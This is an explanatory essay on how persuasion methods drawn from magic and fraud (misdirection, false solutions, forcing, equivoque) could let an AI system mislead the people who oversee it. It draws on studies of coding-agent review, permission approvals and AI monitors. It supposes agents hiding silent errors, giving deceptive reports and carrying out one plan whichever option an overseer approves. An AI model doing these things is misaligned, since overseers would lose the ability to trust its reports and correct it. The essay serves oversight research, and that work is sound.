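# What magic tricks and scams show about how persuasive AI could mislead its human overseers

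## Overseers, persuasion and the comparison with magic and fraud

An overseer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person whose job is to check, approve, correct or judge what the system does or says. A programmer who approves code from an AI is an overseer. So is a rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers, a choice that companies then use to train the chatbot. The role usually goes to experts in the field concerned or to people trained to spot AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Oversight works only if these people judge correctly, and a persuasive AI system could mislead them. Magicians and con artists have been misleading people for much longer, and psychologists have tested some of their methods. Those tests offer limited guidance on how an AI system could mislead an overseer and what might prevent it.

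### What a programmer sees and misses

Coding agents are AI systems that write software, edit files and run commands with little help. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people overseeing one. In one task, the agent had to write a billing function that keeps a running total of a member's charges and treats approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The programmer saw the task brief, some plausible Python code, the agent's comments and a set of automatic checks that the code passed. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but the programmer would notice this only by looking for it. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should be zero.

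The researchers had planted the error. Each participant faced two silent errors like this, and participants fixed the error in 28 of the 71 attempts with a usable result. The rate ranged from 75% on the billing task to 8% on the hardest task, so the overall figure describes these particular errors rather than programmers in general. More worryingly, in 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%), participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

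In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 of these, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work, which might not reveal a missing refund. In five attempts, the participant produced output that exposed the error but did not recognise it. People also rely on passing checks outside the laboratory. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a paper on tools for programmers, notes that developers find agents' code hard to review and often rely on test results.

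A coding agent also asks permission to run commands, install packages and read files as it works. These actions may leave no trace in the finished code, so careful code review may not reveal them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review.

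Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests how often that habit can let dangerous commands through. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with its own automatic check. The testers also worked in a mock environment where they had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own files may do better. In ordinary work, though, users approve 97% of requests.

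The AI system did not argue for anything in either experiment. The bad code and the bad command appeared among good ones. An AI system that argued for bad code or commands might get more of them past an overseer, and in experiments AI systems are now more persuasive than expert humans.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether by fair means or not. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, also use the word broadly, partly because people and AI systems told to change someone's mind tend to mix fair and unfair methods. They distinguish rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the other person can inspect, from manipulation, which works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement, usually without their noticing. The *International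 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. Deception is the kind of manipulation that works by giving someone a false belief.

These definitions fit human beings better than machines. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for instance, defines deception as *deliberately* causing false beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can do anything deliberately. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition that avoids this dispute. A system counts as believing a statement if it acts differently when the statement is true and when it is false. It persuades if it acts as though the statement it promotes were true, and deceives if it does not. Experimenters can test this by changing the system's inputs and watching what it does. Under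 this definition, a system can deceive without lying. Suppose an agent truthfully reports that the billing code passed every check, but avoids the refund function whenever its own work depends on a correct balance. The report could be deceptive if the agent used it to promote the claim that the code works.

An honest argument can also mislead an overseer, most simply when the arguer is mistaken. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that had not been instructed to mislead anyone. They were warned that its answers were right most of the time but not always, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. When GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer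 still rose during the research, though less than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing against the answer and had taken this as support. After their research, participants were right on 73% or 74% of the questions, about the same as if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75%.

A case built only from true facts can also mislead if it leaves out the facts on the other side, and Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line here between rational persuasion and manipulation. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, goes further and argues that a capable AI would seldom need to lie, since it could highlight some evidence and ignore the rest. Its author admits to not having justified this strongly. Selective evidence still matters for oversight, because an overseer who checks each sentence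 for truth would find nothing to correct.

### Automation bias and oversight protocols

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. Overseers can have this weakness before the machine has argued for anything. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure it in a study of pathology. People first judge a case alone, then see a wrong machine output, and the measure is how often they give up a correct judgement. If a pathologist reads 100 slides correctly, sees wrong advice on all of them and changes 8 answers, the rate is 8%. This method isolates the harm the machine does, because the person had already given the right answer. The evidence on what makes the bias worse is mixed, and time pressure seems to matter in some tasks but not in others.

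Recchia and colleagues attribute their result to a related bias, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The two can work in sequence, when a person first accepts the machine's answer and then favours information that supports it while researching the question. Expertise does not reliably prevent this kind of influence, since in one experiment professional analysts adopted the preferences of a coding agent. Deference is also often sensible, because overruling an adviser that has been right for months takes a good reason. For that reason, according to the forum post, busy officials will probably believe a capable AI even when it misleads them.

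Telling overseers to pay attention is therefore a weak remedy. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for checking work, so it does not rely on the checker's alertness alone. For the billing task, a protocol might require a separate test for every kind of transaction in the brief, with the correct balance written down beforehand. The programmer would then find the refund error without having suspected it. But a fixed procedure can also fail. Recchia and colleagues gave half their participants a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer, and this group did no better than the others.

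### Why magicians and con artists are worth studying

*Extended Goal Recognition*, a paper on what AI researchers can learn from magic, counts magicians and con artists among a handful of professional deceivers. It studies them because a false belief that someone produced on purpose can be traced to its causes, while a true belief reveals little about how a person came to hold it. *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* notes that magicians have spent millennia experimenting informally with perception, attention and memory. Magicians drop tricks that audiences see through, and con artists earn nothing from swindles that nobody falls for, so the methods that survive are ones that work on people. According to *The Construction of Impossibility*, most conjuring textbooks include the principle that the secret action should look exactly like the natural action it replaces. The dangerous command in Anthropic's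 test met that standard in one respect, since it arrived in the same kind of prompt as all the harmless ones.

Trial and error can show a magician *that* a method works without showing *why*, so a magician's explanation of a trick is a hypothesis that needs testing by experiment. Rensink and Kuhn (2015), in *A framework for using magic to study the mind*, set out how psychologists could turn magicians' knowledge into experiments, and some such experiments have gone against magicians' explanations. Cole and Millett (2023), in *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, tested the French Drop, in which a performer seems to take a coin from one hand with the other but leaves it where it was. According to magic textbooks, the performer must look at the empty hand. Cole and Millett showed 96 people a video of the trick, with the performer's head visible for half of them and covered for the rest.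 In each group, 9 of 48 people thought the coin was in the wrong hand. None of their eight experiments, on this trick and on a method of influencing card choices, supported the magicians' explanation. Their videos fooled few people, so they were a poor test of what strengthens the illusion. But De Lucas and Duñabeitia (2026), in *Magic and cognition*, reviewed 55 studies and likewise found no clear support for the idea that magicians have privileged psychological knowledge. The most consistent evidence was on attention and misdirection.

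An AI system could also learn to persuade by trial and error during training. Jones and Bergen point out that developers can reward a model directly for output that persuades people, and that clicks or expressions of agreement supply quick feedback. Raters who compare two answers also provide feedback. If they prefer an answer because it sounds right, training strengthens whatever made it sound right, even if nobody intended to deceive them. It is an open question whether training would lead AI systems to exploit the same human weaknesses that conjurors do, and the comparison with magic alone cannot settle it.

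Fraud victims, unlike the audience at a magic show, have something to lose. *In their own words* defines fraud as deception for illegal financial gain and studies both victims and near victims. The near victims are especially useful here because they can describe how they recognised the fraud.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Findings about magic audiences and fraud victims may not apply to AI overseers, whom employers appoint, often for relevant expertise. A theatre audience has agreed to be fooled, knows a trick is coming and loses nothing by missing the method. Fraud victims have not agreed to be fooled, but they are not a cross-section of the public, because fraudsters choose whom to approach and focus on those who respond.

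Unlike a spectator at a magic show, an overseer can also keep records, reread and consult colleagues. Rereading helps when the evidence is in plain view. Cole and Millett describe an experiment in which a magician openly dropped a cigarette and most viewers missed it, but far more saw it on a second viewing. In the French Drop, however, one hand hides the coin's fall, so attention to the right spot would not reveal it. Similarly, an overseer could find the missing refund by rereading the code, but a command that copied a password file might leave nothing in the code to reread, and then only a record of the agent's actions would help. Few developers seem to use these advantages. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 20% said that they log or audit agent actions, and 21% that they rely on another developer when reviewing an agent's code.

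A magic show lasts an evening, but an overseer may work with the same system for months and receive mostly sound work, which could make the overseer less vigilant. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of this effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

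### Four questions and two units

Four questions make it possible to compare a card trick with a telephone fraud or an AI agent:

1. Which human weakness did the deceiver use?
2. How strong is the evidence for that weakness?
3. Has an AI system used the same weakness on people?
4. What protected those who saw through the deception?

Anthropic's test with a dangerous command supports some conclusions better than others. The weakness was probably habit, since people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. The experiment was large, and testers refused less often after many requests, which fits this explanation. But the experimenters chose the command, so no AI system exploited the habit. It is an inference that an agent could slip in a harmful request late in a long session. As protection, an automatic classifier screens each command, and it blocked 89% of the commands that the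 testers saw.

If an effect has been shown only with human deceivers, the claim that AI could produce it is still an inference, however plausible. Studies with AI are also limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to learn how people oversee AI at work.

Researchers commonly report the size of an effect either in percentage points, which are the difference between two percentages, or as a percentage of the starting level. The same change can sound like a different result depending on which they use. When refusals in Anthropic's test went from about 17% to about 5%, they fell by 12 percentage points, or about 70% of the starting level.

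Researchers often use standard deviations to express the size of an effect on measures with no natural scale, such as agreement with a statement. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a message raises the average by 5 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 standard deviations. Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's *d*, and a common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

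In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62.2% of their time on the task without typing when they fixed a silent error, compared with 42.5% when they missed it. This difference of 19.7 percentage points, or 1.29 standard deviations, is large, but its cause is unclear. Participants may well have used the pauses to read and think, and ordering people to stop typing would not make them notice a missing refund.

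## Misdirection: missing what happens in plain view

Misdirection means steering a spectator's attention, memory or reasoning so that they miss how a trick is done. Most of the research concerns attention. People who are focused on one thing can miss another in plain view, an effect that magicians relied on long before psychologists named it inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people count the passes in a basketball video, and many never notice someone in a gorilla suit walking among the players.

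### The vanishing cigarette

Gustav Kuhn, a psychologist who also performs magic, built a trick around the effect. *Magic and fixation* (Kuhn and Tatler, 2005) describes how he performed it live for 20 people, one at a time. Kuhn put a cigarette in his mouth the wrong way round, went to light it, and pretended to notice his mistake. While his left hand turned the cigarette round, his right hand dropped the lighter into his lap. He then looked at his right hand, raised it and snapped his fingers to show that the lighter had gone. At that moment his left hand let go of the cigarette 10 to 15 centimetres above the table, and it too fell into his lap. The falling cigarette was in full view for 140 milliseconds, against a black jumper.

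Ten of the viewers had come to rate pictures and did not expect a trick, and none of them saw the cigarette fall. The researchers told the other ten that a cigarette and a lighter would disappear and asked them to work out how, and two of these saw it fall. The warning was not enough for the other eight, and it may not have helped at all, since chance could easily produce this difference in groups so small. When Kuhn repeated the trick for the 18 people who had missed the drop, all of them described it correctly.

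Eye tracking showed that nobody blinked during the drop. People who missed it were looking, on average, 19 degrees away from the cigarette, about the width of a spread hand at arm's length. The two who saw it the first time were looking about as far away, at 18 and 21 degrees. On the second viewing, only 4 of the 16 people with usable recordings looked straight at the falling cigarette. The other 12 saw it out of the corner of their eye by shifting their attention without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention.

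The trick worked unusually well live. When Kuhn and others later showed it on video, only 43% of viewers missed the drop, according to Barnhart, Costela and colleagues (2019) in *Microsaccades reflect the dynamics of misdirected attention in magic*. However, the cigarette was in view for about 100 milliseconds longer on the video, which may be part of the reason more viewers noticed the drop.

### A coin in view for half a second

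The cigarette trick has two weaknesses as an experiment. First, people who missed the drop might work out afterwards that the cigarette must have fallen. In a later study, Kuhn and a colleague digitally removed a falling lighter from a video. Nobody claimed to have seen it fall, but 40% named the right method when asked to guess. Second, an eye movement takes at least 150 milliseconds to plan and carry out, so the cigarette had gone before anyone could react by looking at it. Barnhart and Goldinger (2014), in *Blinded by magic*, designed a trick that avoids both problems.

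In their 22-second video, Barnhart puts a silver coin on a patterned mat, covers it with a napkin, and lays a second napkin on the other side. While he shows the inside of a cup to the camera, a hidden string pulls the coin across the mat to the second napkin, and the coin is in view for about 550 milliseconds. The video stops before anything magical happens, and the researchers asked viewers where the coin was. Those who had missed the move had seen nothing that needed explaining, so they named the first napkin.

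Of 33 students, 18 (55%) missed the coin moving. Another 34 students first watched three videos in which the coin stayed put, and said where it was after each. When the coin did move, only 6 of them (18%) missed it. Magicians would have predicted the opposite, because they repeat a harmless action to make a later, deceptive one look normal. Barnhart and Goldinger think that an unfamiliar video demands a lot of attention and that practice freed some of it. These students also knew they would have to say where the coin was, which may have helped.

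In Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, by contrast, people refused the command less often after many harmless requests. Both results can be right, because three short videos are very different from fifty approvals. The students also had to answer a question about the coin each time and learnt at once whether they were wrong, while Anthropic's testers could approve a request without reading it. Asking overseers a specific question about each request might therefore keep them more alert, but neither experiment tested this.

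Some further evidence suggests that knowing what to look for helps. Barnhart and colleagues told 61 students that the coin might move, and the students then located it correctly 94% of the time, even while memorising coloured dots shown inside the cups. These students also had practice and feedback, so the warning alone does not explain their accuracy. De Lucas and Duñabeitia also report that viewers who already knew the method of a filmed trick were better at spotting it. In contrast, the warned viewers of the live cigarette trick knew only that the objects would vanish, not where to look.

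### Looking without noticing

In *Magic and Misdirection*, Hergovich and Oberfichtner (2016) compared several ways of distracting people from the same secret action. They showed 120 students and staff at the University of Vienna one of five versions of a video of a cups-and-balls trick. In every version, Oberfichtner lifts a cup and puts a large green ball into it without trying to hide the ball, which is fully visible for at most 134 milliseconds. The versions differ only in what else happens at that moment. Each participant watched one version twice and explained after each viewing how the green ball had got under the cup.

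| What happened as the ball went in | Failed to explain it, first viewing | Second viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Performer kept looking at the table | 1 of 24 (4%) | 0 of 24 |
| Performer looked into the camera | 13 of 24 (54%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| A red ball appeared elsewhere on the table | 13 of 24 (54%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Performer looked at an empty spot on the table | 9 of 24 (38%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
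| A red ball appeared and the performer looked at it | 16 of 24 (67%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

Everyone knew they were about to watch a magic trick, but 52 of the 120 still couldn't explain it correctly after the first viewing. The four distractions all worked, but the groups were too small to rank them. A rate of 54% among 24 people is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The measure is also imperfect, because people could deduce the answer. Only 45 of the 68 who explained the trick correctly on the first viewing said they had seen the ball go in.

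Viewers of the version with eye contact spent nearly as long looking at the area where the ball went in as viewers of the version without distraction, but 13 of them failed to explain the trick, compared with 1. The performer's glance apparently drew their attention while their eyes stayed mostly on the right area.

Where people look still matters somewhat. Across all five versions, people who explained the trick had looked at the right area for 754 milliseconds of the crucial second, and people who failed had looked there for 484. Barnhart and Goldinger also found that students who missed the coin had looked more at the cup and less at the coin's path. But half a second is long enough to notice the coin and then look at it, so noticing may have caused the eye movements. Barnhart and Goldinger cite a study of the gorilla video in which the time people spent looking at the gorilla did not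 predict whether they noticed it, even though it was on screen for five seconds.

People also misjudge where they have looked. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe an experiment in which people who had spotted the method of a trick believed they had looked at the crucial spot more often than people who had missed it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who spotted the method had seen it out of the corner of their eye. If overseers are similar, their account of a check is weak evidence of what they noticed. A log might show that a reviewer kept a file open for ten minutes, and the reviewer might sincerely remember reading it all, but they could still have failed to notice the missing refund.

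The effect of the performer's gaze seems to conflict with the French Drop experiment, in which covering the performer's head made no difference. Hergovich and Oberfichtner argue that magicians use gaze in two ways, either looking away from something that really happens, as in the Vienna videos, or looking towards something that does not happen, such as a coin passing from hand to hand. Gaze may be more reliable for hiding a real event than for suggesting a false one. In *Don't look now*, Tatler and Kuhn (2007) found that viewers of the cigarette trick followed the magician's eyes even when forewarned.

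### False memories and false solutions

Misdirection of memory works after the event. A magician might sum up a trick by saying that the spectator shuffled the cards and then chose one, when the choice came first, and the spectator may later remember the wrong order. The evidence for this is much thinner. De Lucas and Duñabeitia found ten studies of emotion and memory, but most are about curiosity, surprise or enjoyment. One did find that people who do not believe in the paranormal were better at remembering details that could expose a deception. In the Vienna experiment, 4 of the 52 people who got the method wrong said they had *seen* what they described. False sightings in the study included signs of video editing and the hand of an accomplice. These four people may have had a false memory or been unwilling to call their answer a guess.

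Misdirection of reasoning affects how people explain what they saw, for example by planting a false solution. Thomas and Didierjean (2016), in *Magicians fix your mind*, used a trick in which the magician appeared to predict which of six face-down cards a participant would choose. The secret was that all six cards were the same. Before the trick, some participants heard the magician claim that he could influence their choice with his gestures. The claim was far-fetched, but participants who heard it were less likely to find the secret.

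Accounts of this experiment differ on how long the effect lasted. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that 80% of participants still failed when invited to look for another explanation, and that the false one had already been ruled out by then. In a later paper with Kuhn, the researchers who ran the experiment say participants were only asked what they would suggest *if* their solution were wrong. They report that most people found the true solution once the experimenter had explicitly ruled out the false one. Their first-hand account is probably more reliable.

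That later paper, Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn's *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?*, tested a more plausible false solution. Thomas put the queen of clubs on top of a deck and then produced it from his back pocket. He had a second queen of clubs in the pocket all along. He performed one of three versions for each of 120 students:

- In one version, he showed that his hand was empty before he reached into his pocket. Of 40 students, 35 (88%) worked out that there was a duplicate card.
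- In another, he moved his hand as if he were clumsily hiding the card in it, and reached straight into his pocket. Only 5 of 40 students (13%) found the secret, and 33 thought he had carried the card in his hand.
- In the last, he made the same clumsy movement, but then stopped and opened his hand to show that it was empty. Of 40 students, 24 (60%) found the secret.

In the last version, the students had seen for themselves that the false solution was impossible, and only one still proposed it. Even so, they did worse than students who had never considered it. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the students gave up the idea of a hidden card but kept its assumption that there was only one queen of clubs. The students had unlimited time to answer, so time pressure cannot explain the result.

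Something similar could happen with the billing code. Suppose the balance looks slightly wrong and an AI system suggests a rounding error. The programmer checks the rounding and finds nothing wrong, but keeps looking for an arithmetic mistake when the real problem is that the code ignores refunds. This example is hypothetical, and the research on card tricks does not show how often this would happen. Goldsmiths' *Magic trick study*, an announcement of the research result, makes a similar leap when it suggests that disproved ideas might also limit how people judge news stories, which the researchers had not tested.

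Expertise may not solve the problem. Thomas and colleagues cite experiments in which chess masters had to find the quickest route to checkmate. When a familiar five-move solution was available, most found it and missed a shorter one, which they could find easily when it was the only solution. They said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the pieces in the familiar solution.

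### How solid the evidence is

Several laboratories, using different tricks, have found that noticing depends on more than where people look, which is why the review by De Lucas and Duñabeitia judged the evidence on attention to be the strongest. But the reviewers rated only 3 of the 17 individual studies on attention as higher in quality, while 9 raised moderate concerns and 5 raised substantial ones. Across the whole review, the median sample was 50 people, and many of the researchers did not calculate beforehand how many participants they needed. Most participants were university students or other adults in Britain and the United States.

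The large effects are probably real, since a jump from 1 in 24 to 13 in 24 is hard to attribute to chance, even in a small study. The exact rates are less trustworthy, as the difference between the live and filmed cigarette tricks suggests. Bias may also have affected the results, because one of the researchers performed the trick in each of the cigarette, coin, cups-and-balls and queen of clubs experiments. On video, everyone in a group sees the same performance, but Thomas performed live and knew which version he was giving, so he could have made one version more convincing without meaning to.

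### From magic tricks to long AI output

Hergovich and Oberfichtner say they do not claim their results apply outside magic. The tricks that exploit attention all depend on an event that lasts about half a second or less, while an AI system's written answer stays on the page. The claim that an AI could hide an error in a long report by drawing the reader's attention elsewhere therefore rests only on analogy. The analogy is closer for an overseer who watches an agent's actions scroll past live than for one who reads a saved log.

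An AI system that writes text chooses what to emphasise, though it has no gaze for the reader to follow. If a summary lists two risks at the top, a reader may look for those and overlook a third in the body of the report. This is plausible, and human raters do miss errors in AI answers, but that could be because they are tired or lack the relevant knowledge. A large volume of information can also persuade people, but that is different from hiding something in it. In the study of coding agents, some programmers produced output that exposed an error and did not recognise it. That looks like inattentional blindness, but nobody had steered their attention, and they may have misunderstood what the code should do.

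The findings on false solutions are more likely to apply to AI oversight, because they do not depend on speed. AI systems constantly offer explanations, and an overseer who has rejected one may still keep its assumptions. But none of the experiments with magic tricks used an AI as the deceiver, so it is still an inference that an AI could exploit either weakness.

A second viewing was the most effective protection, though it did not help everyone. All 18 people who had missed the cigarette drop saw it the second time. In Vienna, failures fell from 52 to 15. Of the 24 students who missed the sliding coin, 9 missed it again, even though the researchers had told them their answer was wrong.

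Rereading may help overseers less than a second viewing helped these spectators. When a cigarette vanishes, the audience knows something must have happened to it. An overseer reading code that contains a silent error has no such clue, and may reread it with the same assumptions as before. A specific question, such as what the code does with a refund, could partly make up for the missing clue.

### Whether an AI monitor would do better

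A computer can examine every frame of a video, so processing another part of the image should not make it miss a falling cigarette. *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception* (Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues, 2019) explored this idea with a neural network that tracked coins in videos of magic tricks. A person marked the coins' positions in some frames of each trick. When a coin was out of sight, she marked where she thought it was, and the network learnt to do the same.

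Two of the seven coin tricks would fool both the network and a human viewer, because the coin was hidden and the network had learnt to make the same wrong guess as a person. Three others would fool only the human. In one of these, the magician openly placed a coin on the table while the viewer's attention was elsewhere, and the network tracked it. The magician performed the last two badly on purpose. One fooled neither, and the other fooled only the network, which had learnt to look for a circle and failed to recognise a coin flying edge-on.

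This was more a demonstration than a test. The researchers themselves judged which tricks would fool people, and the network had trained on frames from the same videos it later tracked. It also did not understand language, so the magician could not have misled it with words.

Current multimodal models, which take in both images and text, can follow a magician's narration, so it can also mislead them. *MagicBench* (Da Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 402 videos of magic tricks in which the narration departs from what really happens. Narration that named the relevant objects helped the models find them, even when what it said about them was false. When the narration gave no such cue, the models scored 12.4% lower than with the video alone. Tests that pointed the models to the right part of the picture, or magnified the crucial detail, suggested that they could still reason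 about what they saw, but they seemed to have trouble searching the picture without words to guide them.

A monitor that reads an agent's log and the agent's commentary on it might have a similar weakness and search mainly where the commentary points. This inference from magic videos to text still needs to be tested. The evidence that AI monitors can outperform people at simpler checks is more direct. In Anthropic's test, the automatic classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands, while few of the testers refused theirs. But no agent had tried to justify those commands, so the test does not show how well the classifier would resist misleading commentary.

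## Forcing: steered choices that feel free

A force is a magician's technique for controlling a choice, or its outcome, while the chooser feels free. When a spectator picks "any card" and the magician has predicted it, a force is a likely explanation. Unlike misdirection, which stops people noticing something that happened, a force gives them a wrong idea of *why* they ended up with a particular card. An overseer who is similarly wrong about why they reached a decision could approve the wrong thing.

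### Three kinds of force

Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, sorts forces by the point at which the magician intervenes:

- A selection force makes one option more likely to be picked. The spectator does choose, and could have chosen differently.
- An outcome force cuts the link between the choice and the result. The spectator chooses freely but gets the same card regardless.
- An interpretive force settles what the choice meant after the spectator has made it.

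*A Psychologically Based Taxonomy of Magicians' Forcing Techniques*, an earlier paper by Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn, divides forces into only two classes. It counts interpretive forces as outcome forces because both guarantee the result. Selection forces only shift the odds, so magicians who use them need a backup plan.

A successful force must also leave the spectator with a sense of agency, which is the feeling that a choice, action or outcome was their own doing. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to rate, from 0 to 100, how free they felt or how much control they had.

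### Tilting the choice

In the position force, the magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks a spectator to push one forward. Most people use their right hand, and the third card from their left is the easiest to reach. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, tested this in a university cafeteria in two experiments of 100 people each. Overall, 52% pushed the third card, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

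People who took the third card felt about as free as those who took another. In the first experiment, those who took it guessed that 40% of people would make the same choice, but 55% did. If 25 people in every 100 would have taken the third card anyway, its position accounts for about 27 of the 52 who took it, though nobody, including the people themselves, could say which 27.

A small change of wording weakened the force. In the second experiment, the experimenter asked half the participants to "push a card" and the other half to "choose a card, and then push it". In the first group, 60% pushed the third card, compared with 36% in the second. The second group also felt freer. Those who took a different card typically said they had first thought of the third one and then changed their mind. A permission request that asks an overseer to make a decision might likewise work better than one that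 asks them to press a key to continue. But the result may not carry over, because commands, unlike face-down cards, give people a reason to prefer one over another.

In the riffle force, the magician flips through a deck in front of the spectator and asks them to pick a card by eye, but shows the target card slightly longer than the rest. When Olson and colleagues tested it live in 2015, 98% of people picked the target and felt completely free, according to Pailhès and colleagues' classification. When a computer program flipped through the cards instead, again showing the target slightly longer, people picked it only 30% of the time over 28 trials each, PBS reported. Rensink, who worked on the study, suggested that the rate was lower because the computer version lacked the social side of a magic trick. The live version may also have worked better because a magician can riffle the deck so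 that the target is the only card the spectator sees properly.

In the classic force, the magician times the spread of the cards so that the target card reaches the spectator's fingers just as they close. A study in Buenos Aires used this and the riffle force in what looked like a magic show. Participants felt as free about forced choices as about choices they had really made, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*.

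Conversation can tilt a choice too. In a force devised by the British mentalist Derren Brown, the performer claims to be sending the spectator a card by thought. Pailhès and Kuhn, in *Mind control trick*, describe how the performer's hands outline a diamond while he asks the spectator to imagine a screen, and then draw little 3s in the air while he asks them to imagine the numbers on the card. Medical Xpress (2020) gives the results of an experiment with this force:

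| Card written down | Share of participants | Share if all 52 cards were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Three of diamonds | 17.8% | 1.9% |
| Any three | 38.9% | 7.7% |
| Any diamond | 33.3% | 25% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because people name some cards, such as the ace of spades, far more often than others. The number seems to have had more effect than the suit. The force still failed with more than four in five people. That failure rate would ruin a magic show, but it might not matter to someone trying to influence thousands of people at once.

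Some scripts backfire. Dai Vernon's five-card force is meant to lead people to the four of hearts by making the other cards look too obvious. Pailhès and colleagues report that only 13% chose the four of hearts with Vernon's original script, which draws attention to two of the other cards, compared with 41% with simpler reverse-psychology instructions.

### A cut that changes nothing

The criss-cross force is an outcome force, and it takes four steps:

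1. The magician starts with the target card on top of the deck.
2. The spectator lifts off as many cards as they like and puts them down beside the rest. The target is now on top of the pile they lifted.
3. The magician lays the other pile across it, as if to mark the cut.
4. After a moment's chat, the magician removes the upper pile, points to the card underneath and tells the spectator to take "their" card. It is the target.

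In this card force, the spectator can cut the deck anywhere and will always receive the same card. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) performed it for 30 people in *The Apparent Action Causation*. For another 30, the experimenter stacked the piles the other way round, so they received the card they had really cut to. Only 2 of the 30 people in the forced group realised that their cut had made no difference. Both groups felt about equally in control, and the data were 3.8 times as likely if the groups did not differ in this as if they did.

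The average control rating was only 47 out of 100, though, and even the people who determined their card couldn't see what it was when they chose. So the experiment shows that people could not tell whether their action had mattered, but not that they felt much control.

Magicians believe that the chat in step 4 is essential because it makes the spectator forget which pile is which. The 91 magicians in one survey considered the delay and the distraction the most important factors. Pailhès and Kuhn tested this on 90 more people, some of whom saw the trick with a delay but no distraction, and some with neither. Only 4 of the 90 understood that the card was forced, with no more than two in any group.

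The researchers then tried to expose the trick by writing a different number on the back of every card. Spectators could now see that the card they received had the same number as the card that started on top of the deck, but only 5 of 30 realised what had happened. When the experimenter left out the cross and just pointed to the original top card after the cut, 14 of 30 realised. Pailhès and Kuhn think people replace an unfamiliar procedure with a familiar one, in which they get the card they cut to. Those who missed the trick in the simpler version typically said they had expected to get the card they cut to and had paid no attention to the numbers.

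An AI agent could do something similar by offering an overseer two plans and carrying out the same one whichever they approved. A log of the agent's actions would reveal this only to someone who compared it with the plan the overseer approved, as with the numbers on the cards.

### Equivoque: deciding afterwards what an answer meant

Equivoque, also known as the magician's choice, is an interpretive force. Suppose there is a key and a wallet on the table, and the magician wants the spectator to end up with the key. The magician asks the spectator to touch one of them:

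- If the spectator touches the key, the magician takes away the wallet.
- If the spectator touches the wallet, the magician takes away the wallet.

The spectator sees only one of these branches, so they can't compare them. The force depends on the word "touch", which can mean either keeping or rejecting. The word "choose" would expose the trick because it implies keeping.

With four cards, A, B, C and D, it takes two rounds. If C is the target, the magician first asks the spectator to touch any two cards:

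| Cards touched | What the magician does | Cards left |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Keeps them, removes B and D | A and C |
| B and C | Keeps them, removes A and D | B and C |
| C and D | Keeps them, removes A and B | C and D |
| A and B | Removes them | C and D |
| A and D | Removes them | B and C |
| B and D | Removes them | A and C |

C is always left, along with one other card. The magician then asks the spectator to touch one of the two. If they touch C, the magician keeps it and removes the other card. If they touch the other card, the magician removes it. All 6 × 2 = 12 possible sequences end with C. In six of them, the magician keeps the touched cards in one round and removes them in the other, which ought to look suspicious.

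In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn tested a four-card version of the force on 101 people and analysed the results for 97. On average, people rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at 80 out of 100, and the impact of their choices on the final card at 53. None of them worked out the method. The 46% who had been through an inconsistent sequence rated the impact of their choices about the same as the others did.

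Repetition usually spoils a trick, so the researchers performed this one three times in a row for another 50 people. Again nobody worked it out. People rated their choice as less free, perhaps because they sensed something was wrong, but their ratings of the trick's impact did not fall significantly. However, they saw the face of their card only after the third round, so they had less chance to learn from the repetition.

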